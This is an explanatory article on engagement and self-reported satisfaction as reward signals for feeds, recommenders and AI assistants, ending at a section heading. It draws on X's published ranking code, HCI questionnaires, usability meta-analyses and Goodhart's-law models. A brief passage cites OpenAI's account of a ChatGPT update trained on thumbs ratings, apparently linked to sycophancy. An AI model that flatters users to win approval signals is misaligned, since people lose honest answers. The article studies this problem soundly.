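# Engagement and reported satisfaction as reward signals in adaptive systems

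## What a reward signal is, and what engagement and satisfaction measure

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows or does in response to the people who use it. Examples range from a word processor that moves a user's favourite commands to the top of a menu to a recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or songs in a feed. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are also adaptive systems, because their makers retrain them partly on users' reactions. All of these systems need a reward signal, which is the quantity that designers tune or train the system to raise.

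Engagement and reported satisfaction are two alternative reward signals. Engagement is what users do with a system, such as clicking, watching, replying or staying. Reported satisfaction is what users say, when asked, about how good an item, a session or the whole service was. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement. Critics argue that this pulls systems away from what users say satisfies them.

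### The adaptive loop

Most adaptive systems repeatedly observe the user, predict a score for each thing they could do next, act on those scores, and learn from the result. These steps are unusually easy to follow in the feed of X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of the code.

When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, who examined the 2025 release. It scores the candidates, filters out old, already seen or unsafe posts, and mixes the rest with advertisements. In the notes to a newer release, X (2026) describes the scoring. A neural network takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares, and estimates the probability of fifteen different actions on each post. The software then computes

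score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action).

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The system puts the highest-scoring posts in the feed, then adds the user's response to the history it uses for its next predictions.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that this formula mixes two different things. The probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the company's judgment of what each action is worth. In the 2023 version a predicted reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a provocative post has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like, and a pleasant post has chances of 0.5%, 3% and 30%. The provocative post scores 0.33 and the pleasant one about 0.25, so the provocative post ranks higher. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. With that weight, and the other two left as they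 were, the provocative post drops to 0.16 and the pleasant one to about 0.21. The order flips although the user's tastes are exactly the same. (Outsiders can't be sure which values run in production: Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the live code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not release.)

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the slower loop behind ChatGPT, an assistant. Engineers first train a pre-trained language model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training process rates them according to a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.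 In April 2025, one update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. X's feed can respond to one person's latest clicks, whereas this kind of training changes the assistant for everyone who receives the new version.

Users can't grade every candidate post or draft answer, so engineers train a reward model, which predicts the reward signal for each output. A feed's engagement predictor is one example. A model that predicts survey answers could serve the same purpose, and Cunningham and colleagues see no difference in principle between the two.

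The ranking formula is only one of the places where a number exerts pressure. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, distinguish four levels at which a company can "maximise" a metric:

- in the ranking formula itself, as with the predicted probability of a click;
- in the decision to launch a feature, after an experiment of one or two weeks;
- in a team's goals over six to twelve months, which the team checks against users who did not get its new features;
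- in the goals of the whole company, such as revenue or daily active users.

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change using an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns live users to versions of a system. Higher-level goals often concern retention, which means whether users come back after a set time. If managers keep the changes that raise engagement and discard the others, a system can drift towards engagement even if its formula contains no engagement term. Assistants are open to the same pressure. For example, OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

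### What each measure records

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that someone thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. By this definition, engagement is a measurable proxy for something harder to measure. A log can record that a viewer stayed for four minutes, but not why, and a count of replies includes both angry and enthusiastic ones. This ambiguity has consequences on X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 users with the personal values those users had stated in a survey. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts in line with them, according to Stanford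 HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

Engagement signals can also conflict with each other. *CLEAR* (2026) compared Instagram Reels recommendations based on viewers' declared interests with other recommendations to the same group of viewers. Viewers liked 11.55% of the interest-based videos and 9.90% of the others, but spent 10% less time on each interest-based video. The comparison was descriptive, not experimental, so the matching itself may not explain the difference. Still, a claim that engagement rose is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

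Reported satisfaction also comes in several forms. An item-level survey covers one piece of content or one response. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one used by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Once a viewer has watched seven seconds or half the video, Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the player, with "uncertain" as a third option. A user-level survey covers the whole service or the user's recent experience of it, as when YouTube asks people to rate their experience that day. Researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI) tend to prefer longer questionnaires, such as the Questionnaire for User Interaction Satisfaction (QUIS) and the User Engagement Scale (UES). Confusingly, the UES measures self-reported engagement, which is how absorbed or involved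 people say they were rather than a log of what they did.

Likes and thumbs ratings are partly behavior and partly stated opinion. A person who presses thumbs-up is giving an opinion without being asked, so the data come only from people who bother to press. A like may also express something other than whether the item belongs in the feed. Meta, in explaining Facebook's Show More and Show Less buttons, mentions users who like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content.

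### Why platforms rely on engagement

The most obvious reason is that engagement produces far more data than surveys do. Every view of a video leaves a watch time. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues report, the satisfaction question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those appearances get a click, which means at most one answer per 10,000 views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that POPROX, a small academic news recommender, had very low participation in its weekly surveys even though it kept them short. Surveys are still one of the few ways to learn what POPROX's "passive" users think of their recommendations.

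Engagement data is also easy to collect, because people generate it within seconds by using the service, while each survey question interrupts somebody. Engagement has an advantage in launch decisions too, since an experiment lasting a week or two will usually detect a small shift in clicks but not a small shift in how people feel about the service. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook document that describes measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

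Ranking by engagement works commercially. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram than users with the normal feeds. The normal feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement, so the whole difference can't be attributed to ranking by engagement, but a product manager would still be reluctant to give it up after seeing these figures.

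Platforms still use surveys. *USM* (2024) lists two uses for questions inside a video feed: monitoring satisfaction, including in A/B tests, and training a model whose predictions help choose the videos. The second use extends a few users' answers to everyone, and Stray and colleagues regard it as an emerging method for aligning recommenders with human values. They add that the predictions are themselves proxies, which a platform has to keep checking against real answers. These predictions can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Facebook's older rules for guessing interest also did poorly, with viewers confirming only 48.3% of the videos the rules identified as a match. In Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a model trained on survey answers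 raised that share to 63.2%.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about engagement and satisfaction often run three questions together.

1. Do the two measures correlate across people or sessions?
2. Does a given change to the system move both the same way?
3. Does pushing hard on one eventually lower the other?

An invented example shows how engagement and satisfaction can differ. Suppose a feed offers three kinds of video and users split their views equally among them. They watch dull clips for one minute and rate them 2 out of 5, documentaries for four minutes and rate them 5, and cliffhangers for six minutes and rate them 3. Across all views, minutes watched and ratings correlate at about 0.43, so an analyst could truthfully report that people tend to be more satisfied with videos they watch for longer.

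Now the designers change the mix.

| Mix of views | Average minutes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds of all three | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Documentaries replace dull clips | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Cliffhangers replace documentaries | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| Cliffhangers replace everything | 6.00 | 3.00 |

If documentaries, cliffhangers and dull clips each start as a third of the mix, replacing dull clips with documentaries raises both minutes and ratings, while replacing documentaries with cliffhangers raises minutes but lowers ratings. The starting correlation between minutes and ratings is the same in both cases, so the designers could not have used it to predict which result they would get.

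In the table's example, a system that keeps raising minutes might drop the dull clips first, and ratings would rise from 3.33 to 4.33. It would then replace the documentaries with cliffhangers, and ratings would fall to 3.00, below where they started. This is called over-optimisation, which means raising a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Theorists distinguish several ways this can happen. A team that ran its A/B test while the system was dropping dull clips would have correctly found that engagement and satisfaction rose together.

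At Kuaishou, videos that viewers marked as satisfying had higher engagement than those viewers' average, and videos marked as dissatisfying had lower. This is only a correlation, but Li and colleagues then ran a seven-day live test in which a ranking system that learned from survey answers raised both engagement and satisfaction. The test is poor evidence about a system that trains harder on watch time, and seven days is too short to rule out a later reversal.

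Even the correlation between engagement and satisfaction can mislead, because it depends on whether one compares different people or the same person's sessions. Heavy users may be more satisfied than light users because satisfied people return, even if each person regrets their longest sessions. Ranking can also distort correlations. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a feed selects posts on both engagement and quality scores, the posts users see are a poor guide to how the two relate in general. A post with low predicted engagement is shown only if its quality score is high, so the two can be negatively correlated among the posts shown even if they are unrelated in the full pool. Survey answers about posts in a ranked feed can have the same problem whenever the feed used predicted satisfaction to help select those posts.

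### Neither measure is the user's welfare

Suppose a viewer watches a dating show every evening and gives it two stars. Perhaps the show exploits a habit the viewer would like to break, in which case the watch time is misleading. Or perhaps the viewer enjoys the show but is embarrassed to say so, in which case the rating is misleading. The watch time and the rating are the same in both cases. Stray and colleagues list reasons to distrust either kind of evidence. Behaviour reflects cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. Survey answers shift with the wording, and people lean towards answers others would approve of.

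Netflix's five-star ratings separated "great films" from "guilty pleasures" that people also kept watching. *Simple Surveys* (2019) recounts that the company replaced the stars with thumbs, partly to reduce that distinction and bring ratings closer to lasting viewing habits. Such a redesign can narrow the gap between ratings and viewing without making any viewer better or worse off.

Neither agreement nor a gap between engagement and reported satisfaction proves whether content is good for a user. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should override a person's request for dieting videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder. That person might watch every video to the end, rate each one highly, and still be harmed.

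## Measurement studies: how HCI scores engagement and satisfaction, and how well the scores agree

HCI researchers were asking people to rate software long before platforms put survey questions into feeds, and they often recorded how the same people used it. Much of their work concerns construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the intended concept. A valid satisfaction questionnaire should agree with other measures of satisfaction and should not measure something else, such as how fast people work.

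Engagement is hard to test in this way because researchers use the word for different things. In *What is User Engagement?*, Jansen, Guan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 241 articles published between 1993 and 2023. They found definitions so inconsistent that they recommend using "user engagement" for a category rather than for one measurable thing.

### Satisfaction questionnaires: QUIS and the System Usability Scale

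Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, presented the forerunner of the QUIS in 1987. It had 90 questions, five about overall reactions and 85 about particular features, and nobody had yet tested its reliability. A team at the university's Human–Computer Interaction Laboratory then revised it several times.

According to UM Ventures, which markets the university's inventions, the form has three parts: background questions about the user, six scales for overall reactions, and questions on 11 aspects of the interface. *Standardized Methods*, which the US standards agency NIST prepared for a study of password generation, lists screen visibility, terminology and learning among those aspects. Other sections cover manuals, tutorials and software installation, and researchers can leave out any that don't apply.

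Most questions consist of two opposite descriptions with a row of numbers between them. On one version of the form, the University of Maryland's *Questionnaire for User Interface Satisfaction*, users place the software between "terrible" and "wonderful", then between "difficult" and "easy", on a scale from 0 to 9. They can also answer "not applicable". (Another version runs from 1 to 9, so raw scores from the two are not directly comparable.)

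Researchers usually average the answers, either over the whole form or within each section. The section averages are the main reason to use such a long form. A user who gives learning an 8 and terminology a 4 has the same overall average as one who gives both a 6, but designers can see a problem with terminology only in the first user's answers.

Chin, Diehl and Norman tested the questionnaire on 150 members of a PC user group, who rated software they already knew. In *Development of an instrument measuring user satisfaction of the human-computer interface* (1988) they report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Cronbach's alpha is a measure of how consistently people answer the questions on a form. If there are *k* questions, all with equal spread, and the answers to any two of them correlate at *r* on average, then

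alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

A high alpha depends partly on the number of questions. Twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.44 have an alpha of 0.94, while three with the same average correlation have an alpha of only 0.70. A high alpha also doesn't prove validity, since people might answer consistently out of loyalty to a product. Chin and colleagues tested validity by comparing ratings of software that members liked with ratings of software they disliked, but this was a lenient check because the members had formed their opinions before they saw the questionnaire.

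The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote in 1986 at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, is much shorter. Users rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. An analyst subtracts 1 from each odd answer, subtracts each even answer from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5, which gives a score between 0 and 100. Someone who marks 4 for every statement scores 50, so a habit of agreeing does not raise the result.

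The SUS produces one score with no breakdown by feature, so it is better for comparing products than for finding out what is wrong with one. Its first statement, "I think that I would like to use this system frequently", is a forecast of engagement, so even this standard measure of reported satisfaction isn't entirely separate from the engagement researchers might want to compare it with.

### The User Engagement Scale

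The overlap is much larger in the UES. In *A practical approach to measuring user engagement*, O'Brien, Cairns and Hall (2018) define engagement as the depth of a person's investment in an interaction with a digital system, and regard it as more than satisfaction. O'Brien and Toms had built the original scale from a literature review and interviews with people who learned, shopped, searched or played games online. They used a survey of 440 online shoppers to shorten a list of more than 120 candidate questions, then surveyed about 800 recent customers of one company. The finished scale had 31 questions in six groups.

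In 2018 O'Brien and colleagues reanalysed both surveys with newer statistical methods and found that four groups of questions fitted the answers better than six. They kept focused attention, perceived usability and aesthetic appeal, and merged the other three groups into one called reward. Those three covered novelty, the feeling of being drawn in, and whether the experience was a success that people would repeat or recommend. They also made a 12-question short form, with three questions from each group, and checked it on data from 344 people who had used an experimental book-search system.

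| Group | Questions in the full scale | Example, as worded for shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | 7 | "I lost myself in this shopping experience" |
| Perceived usability | 8 | "I found this shopping website confusing to use" |
| Aesthetic appeal | 5 | "This shopping website is attractive" |
| Reward | 11 | "Shopping on this website was worthwhile" |

Thirteen of the 31 questions on the User Engagement Scale (UES), and half of those on its short form, are about usability or appearance. The Questionnaire for User Interaction Satisfaction (QUIS) covers many of the same topics. If a study finds that UES and QUIS scores rise together, part of the agreement comes from asking people similar questions twice. This overlap matters for experiments with adaptive interfaces, some of which use both questionnaires.

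Suppose designers replace a confusing menu, and users' answers to the three usability questions on the short form each improve by two points on a five-point scale. The average of all 12 answers rises by half a point even if nobody is any more absorbed. Reporting the four groups of questions separately would keep readers from mistaking better usability for greater absorption. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that researchers who use only one group are measuring that component and should not call it engagement.

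The two shopping surveys give mixed support for a single engagement score. In the first, one underlying factor accounted for about 37% of the variation in answers, and only one of the seven focused-attention questions was more than weakly related to it. An overall score from that survey would therefore have mainly reflected the other questions, although absorption, which the focused-attention questions measure, is probably what most people mean by "engagement". In the second survey, one factor accounted for 50% of the variation, and nearly every question was related to it.

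O'Brien and colleagues also report mixed findings on whether UES scores correlate with behavioural or physiological measures. The reason is unclear, partly because few researchers have used the full scale. A high UES score is therefore weak evidence that a log would show high engagement.

### What a log can and can't distinguish

The usual log measures are event counts, dwell time on a page or item, time to finish a task, and return visits. They don't depend on anyone's memory, but an analyst still has to decide whether a higher number is good or bad.

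Time is the clearest example of a measure that can be read in opposite ways. Usability testers score less time as better, because someone filing an expense report wants to be done with it, while people who run feeds usually score more time as better, because a viewer can stop at any moment and has chosen not to. Each reading makes sense in its own setting, but many real sessions don't clearly fit either. Someone who spends 40 minutes on a shopping site may be enjoying the browsing or unable to find the returns page.

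O'Brien and colleagues point out that time on task and physiological arousal can each indicate engagement or frustration. In an experiment they describe, Edwards delayed search results to frustrate some participants while recording the electrical activity of their skin. Edwards still had to compare the signals with other measures, including questionnaires, to tell frustrated people from engaged ones.

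Other log measures are ambiguous too. People enter more queries when a subject interests them, but also when their first query fails. Return visits are better evidence that people found something worth coming back for, provided they had a choice. An employee who opens the company's payroll system every month counts as a retained user even if there is no alternative to using it.

### Correlations between satisfaction and performance

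Most studies that compare ratings with behaviour come from usability testing, where participants do tasks set by a researcher. These studies measure speed, errors and whether people finish, so they provide only indirect evidence about clicking and staying. They do show how closely ratings can match logged behaviour under good conditions, when the researcher knows what each person was trying to do and collects the ratings the same day.

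In 1994, Nielsen and Levy reviewed 57 studies and found that in about three-quarters of cases people preferred the interface on which they performed best. The correlation between performance and preference was 0.44. MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* cites this figure when questioning the slogan that designers shouldn't listen to users. In 2000, however, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk found no correlation between effectiveness (accuracy and completion), efficiency (mainly speed) and satisfaction in data from one experiment and a selection of conference papers. They advised researchers to measure all three.

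The two findings can both be true. Nielsen and Levy counted how often performance and preference favoured the same interface. A redesign that makes everyone faster and happier counts as a match, even if the fastest people on each version are no happier than the slowest. Their count comes close to what designers usually want to know, whether a change that improves one measure also improves the other. But it is crude, because it gives a tiny advantage as much weight as a large one. Most of the papers gave too little statistical detail for anything finer.

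Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, got around that problem by asking for raw data. They contacted the authors of 386 studies published between 2003 and 2005, and ended up with 73 usable datasets, averaging 32 participants each. Satisfaction correlated with effectiveness at 0.164 and with efficiency at 0.196. If two measures are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and are related in a straight line), a correlation *r* can be turned into a probability. Pick two users at random. The chance that the more efficient one is also the more satisfied one is

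1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

which is 56% when *r* is 0.196. A coin toss would give 50%.

Satisfaction correlated only weakly with effectiveness and efficiency, but the correlation with effectiveness was positive in 86% of the studies that measured both, and the correlation with efficiency in 81%. Where researchers asked people which interface they preferred, the preferred one was about 20% faster than the other. Hornbæk and Law accept that readers could find these results either encouraging or disappointing.

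Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found much stronger correlations. Their data covered 2,286 users in 90 usability tests, run between 1983 and 2008 on products such as printers, accounting software and websites. Many of the tests came from companies, including Oracle, IBM and Intuit. When people rated each task just after doing it, satisfaction correlated at 0.47 with speed, so in the two-user comparison the faster user has a 66% chance of being the more satisfied one.

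The table compares the two studies. All the figures are positive, meaning that better performance went with higher satisfaction.

| Satisfaction compared with | Hornbæk and Law | Sauro and Lewis: rated after each task | Sauro and Lewis: rated after the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Few errors | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Completing the task | not reported separately | 0.51 | 0.24 |

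### Why the two studies differ

For satisfaction, much of the difference comes from when people gave their ratings. In the studies Hornbæk and Law sampled, participants generally filled out a satisfaction questionnaire only once or twice. When Sauro and Lewis used ratings from the end of the test, their correlations fell to about the level Hornbæk and Law found.

Sauro and Lewis suggest that people who rate a product at the end of a test are also thinking about the brand, past use and customer support. Unreliable questionnaires are a less likely explanation for the low correlation. The end-of-test forms had an average alpha of 0.85, and random error of that size would multiply a correlation by about 0.92 (the square root of 0.85), lowering it from 0.47 to 0.43. The observed correlation was 0.25.

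Part of the agreement behind the high figures comes from the wording of the questions, as it does between the UES and the QUIS. One post-task questionnaire includes the statement that the user is satisfied "with the amount of time it took to complete the tasks", and answers to this would be expected to correlate with time. A rating given straight after a task is good evidence of how the task went, but weaker evidence of whether the person likes the product.

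The tasks also differed. Sauro and Lewis mostly had office tasks with a definite end, such as submitting an expense report, while Hornbæk and Law's sample ranged from clicking on targets to writing privacy rules. In Sauro and Lewis's sample, 98% of the datasets recorded whether people finished, compared with only 21% of Hornbæk and Law's studies. The timing of the ratings can't explain the whole difference between the samples, because the correlation between time and errors, which involves no ratings, also differed. It was 0.51 in Sauro and Lewis's data when they averaged each user's results, and 0.32 in Hornbæk and Law's.

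The correlation also depends on the type of error. Hornbæk and Law separated mistakes along the way, such as a wrong click, from mistakes in the finished work. Mistakes along the way correlated with efficiency at 0.44, and mistakes in the finished work at about 0.16. Wrong clicks take time to correct, whereas a person can finish quickly with a wrong answer. Sauro and Lewis add that participants may not know their final answer is wrong, and an error they don't notice can't affect their ratings. The same problem arises with AI assistants, whose users often can't check what they are told.

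Averaging also changes the correlation. In a small dataset printed by Sauro and Lewis, eight users each attempted four tasks, and satisfaction and errors correlate at −0.69 across the 32 attempts. When the eight users' results are first averaged for each task, the correlation across the four tasks is −0.83. Averaging cancels out some of the differences between individuals, such as a habit of rating everything highly, and leaves the differences between tasks. Two measures can therefore correlate strongly as averages even if one poorly predicts the other for any one person.

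The relation between preference and performance may also differ between users. Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, studied people with different amounts of experience. According to Hornbæk and Law, the relation was weak overall and depended on that experience.

*Usability and User Experience* (2021), a handbook chapter, describes the disagreement as one between published scientific studies, with weak correlations, and industrial tests, with strong ones. This description is accurate but incomplete. A company that sends out a quarterly satisfaction survey shouldn't expect correlations as strong as those in the industrial tests, because its survey resembles the end-of-test questionnaires, with an even longer delay.

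Sauro and Lewis also looked for groups among the measures, using data from 325 people who had scores on all five. Completion, time and errors formed one group, and the two satisfaction ratings formed another. The two ratings correlated with each other at 0.64, more strongly than either did with any performance measure. This supports treating satisfaction as a construct distinct from performance, though related to it.

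### Logged and self-reported use

Some questionnaires ask people how they behaved instead of how they felt, such as how many hours a day they spend on an app. Researchers can check these answers against logs. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use. Self-reports rarely reflected logged use accurately. Questionnaires about "problematic" use had an even weaker association with the logs.

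The first finding is a good reason to prefer logs for measuring time spent. The second is harder to interpret. Problematic use usually means something like loss of control or harm to other parts of life, and one person may have a problem at an hour a day while another has none at four. A weak correlation with time could therefore mean that the questionnaire is a poor measure of problematic use, or that time is.

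Hornbæk and Law found a similar mismatch over much shorter periods. In five studies, people's ratings of how quickly they worked or how satisfied they were with the time taken correlated with actual times at 0.30 on average. In six studies of how well people thought they had done, the average correlation with actual performance was 0.22. Hornbæk and Law call these correlations negligible because neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few studies, though, a moderate correlation could easily be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

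Satisfaction ratings can still be valid, because people who misjudge how long they spent watching videos can know whether they enjoyed them. But this evidence is a reason not to use surveys in place of logs to measure engagement, for example by asking people how often they open an app.

### Predicting satisfaction from behaviour

The opposite substitution, which is using behaviour to predict satisfaction, is more tempting for a platform because it already has the logs.

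For set tasks, behaviour can predict average ratings quite well. *Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times* covers 68 tasks in tests of business applications. For each task, the analysis fits a curve to the completion times:

share of users finished by time *t* = 1 − exp(−((*t* − *a*)/*b*)^*c*).

Here *a* is the minimum time, which the study interprets as clicking time. The typical time beyond that minimum is set by *b*, which the study interprets as thinking time, and *c* describes whether people become more or less likely to finish as time passes. These three numbers explained 66.5% of the variation in satisfaction. Thinking time was the most important predictor, contributing about twice as much as either clicking time or the share of people who completed the task.

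The result is impressive, but with only one curve per task, the model predicts how satisfying a task will be on average, not whether a particular user is satisfied. The researchers also knew what each participant was trying to do, which the operator of a search engine or streaming service has to guess.

A user's intent can reverse the meaning of a behaviour. Someone who looks up a train time may read it on the results page and leave without clicking, completely satisfied, while someone researching a holiday who leaves without clicking has probably found nothing useful. On a music service, a listener who wants background music may be happiest when they don't need to touch the controls for an hour. A listener looking for new songs may skip dozens and still enjoy the session, so a model that counts every skip as dissatisfaction will misjudge them.

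Invented numbers show how badly a model can go wrong if it ignores intent. Suppose these are the shares of visitors to a website who leave satisfied:

| Length of visit | Came to find a fact | Came to browse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 90% | 40% |
| 20 minutes | 30% | 80% |

If half the visitors at each visit length are fact-finders and half are browsers, 65% of short visits and 55% of long ones are satisfying. A model trained only on visit length will learn that long visits are slightly worse. If browsers then come to make up 80% of visitors at each length, the share of satisfying visits changes to 50% for short visits and 70% for long ones. The model will still predict that long visits are worse, although they are now better and nobody's preferences have changed. A model that also received the user's intent would have been right in both cases.

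A service can learn people's intent by asking them why they came, which most can answer on arrival, or by inferring it from their query and first few actions. In an experiment, researchers can assign it. In the book-search studies that O'Brien and colleagues used, participants were told to explore until they were "completely and utterly bored" in one task, and to choose five books to take to a desert island in another. A long session in the first task means that people stayed interested, because they were told to stop when they got bored. In the second, it could mean that they had trouble finding the right books.

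### Faults of questionnaires

Questionnaires also have problems, starting with their wording. Hornbæk and Law counted 106 satisfaction measures in their sample, and only 12 were standard questionnaires. Where they could check reliability, researchers' own forms had an average alpha of 0.74, against 0.81 for standard ones. Six of the researchers' own forms fell below the usual minimum of 0.70, and one was as low as 0.21. At that level, answers to different questions on the form are barely related, so their average means little.

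Standard questionnaires can still be misused. Alphas for the SUS ranged from 0.52 to 0.98 across the 17 datasets in which Sauro and Lewis could calculate them. They suspect that the low values came from small samples and from analysts who forgot to reverse the scores for unfavourable statements. Dropping or rewording questions is also risky because the altered questionnaire may no longer cover the whole concept.

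Memory can distort ratings even within a single session. People may give too much weight to the last task, or to a first task that went unusually well or badly. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, found that the gap between preference and performance can depend on whether people give ratings during use or afterwards. Asking for ratings during a task relies less on memory but interrupts the task, which may change the experience being rated.

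People also tend to be polite when they rate a system, particularly if the person who built it is standing next to them. Hornbæk and Law mention the wish to give socially acceptable answers as one possible reason why people's judgments of their own work didn't match the results. If politeness raises every score by the same amount, it doesn't affect a comparison between two designs. It is a bigger problem when people can tell which design is new and guess which answer the researcher is hoping for.

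The choice of respondents can shape the questionnaire itself. Everyone in the second UES survey had recently bought something from the company in question. One statement, about continuing to shop out of curiosity, did not fit with the rest, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these customers may have come to buy rather than browse. The sample excluded shoppers who gave up without buying anything, although they might have had the most to complain about. This problem is worse in surveys on large platforms, because so few users answer.

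Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. A product that averages 4.8 out of 5 can gain at most 0.2, and people who were content before a change and delighted after it may mark 5 both times. Bunching also hides correlations. If everyone gives the same rating, its correlation with anything else is undefined. Behavioural measures can have the same problem. Sauro and Lewis couldn't calculate a correlation with errors for tasks where nobody made a mistake.

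### Measuring both

Because of these faults, HCI researchers usually advise collecting several kinds of evidence. Sauro and Lewis recommend asking about satisfaction after each task and again at the end, because the two ratings overlap but are not redundant. Hornbæk and Law want researchers to use standard questionnaires where possible, assess the quality of people's work as well as their speed, and publish the correlations between their measures.

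The two pairs of researchers disagree about whether to combine the measures into a single usability score. Sauro and Lewis defend doing so. In their data, one score could retain about 54% of the variation in five measures, and they argue that a buyer who has to choose one product needs some way to combine them. Hornbæk and Law argue that the correlations are too low for this, and that a single score hides information designers need.

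Sauro and Lewis have a reasonable case when a buyer is using the score to rank existing products. A reward signal is different, because a system will change in whatever way raises it. If the signal is the sum of a behavioural measure and a satisfaction rating, the system can improve its total by raising the easier one while the other falls. The developers will notice only if they also track the two separately. A team that tunes an interface on either logged behaviour or user ratings therefore needs to keep checking the other.

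## Theory: when optimising engagement lowers satisfaction

The outcome of maximising one measure depends on why the two measures differ, and correlations from usability tests aren't enough to predict it. Theorists usually assume that each item has a true value to the user, which nobody observes, and that the platform chooses items by some other number. The simplest starting assumption, dropped later, is that users would report this value accurately if asked.

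### A worked example

Suppose that each video in a large pool holds attention partly because it is worth watching and partly for other reasons. Write

E = V + B,

where E is engagement, V is value to the viewer, and B is everything else that holds attention, such as suspense, outrage or autoplay. Measure all three from their averages, choose units so that V has a variance of 1, and assume that V and B are jointly normal. The platform sees only E, and shows the top 1% of videos.

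In a normal distribution, the top 1% averages 2.665 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. Selecting on E therefore changes the average V by

2.665 × Cov(V, E) / SD(E), where Cov(V, E) = Var(V) + Cov(V, B).

| | B is independent of value | B is negatively linked to value |
|---|---|---|
| SD of B | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation between V and B | 0 | −0.6 |
| Cov(V, B) | 0 | −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2 |
| Cov(V, E) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
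| Variance of E | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6 |
| Change in V | 2.665 × 1 / √2 = +1.9 | 2.665 × (−0.2) / √2.6 = −0.33 |

A perfect measure of value would have raised V by 2.67, so independent noise removes about 30% of the possible gain, though the selected videos are still far better than average. In the second column, the selected videos are slightly worse than a random draw, even though value is one of the two components of engagement.

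The direction of the change depends only on the sign of Var(V) + Cov(V, B). With a correlation of −0.6, selection starts to lower V once the SD of B passes 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If B has an SD of 1, no negative correlation is strong enough to cause a loss. A loss therefore requires the other causes of engagement to be negatively correlated with value and to vary more than value does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a general formula for the normal case as selection becomes extreme. The derivation assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which means that optimising the measure always raises the goal.

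Normal distributions rarely produce extreme values, but suppose that a few videos, good and bad alike, have enormous watch times because people fall asleep with them playing. Choosing the top 10% by watch time would mostly pick out good videos, while choosing the top 0.01% might pick out the ones people slept through. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when independent errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. The paper's rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller share than about √(1/*r*² − 1) can be counterproductive, where *r* is the correlation between measure and goal. This threshold is 14% even when *r* is 0.99.

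Independent noise still can't make the selected videos worse on average than the whole pool. A more valuable video needs a smaller boost from noise to pass any threshold, so the videos that pass are at least as good on average as those that don't. Heavy-tailed noise can erase the gain from selection, but selection does worse than choosing at random only if the noise is negatively related to value.

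The normal model also can't represent a system that first helps users and then harms them, because its linear relation means that V either always rises or always falls as selection increases.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

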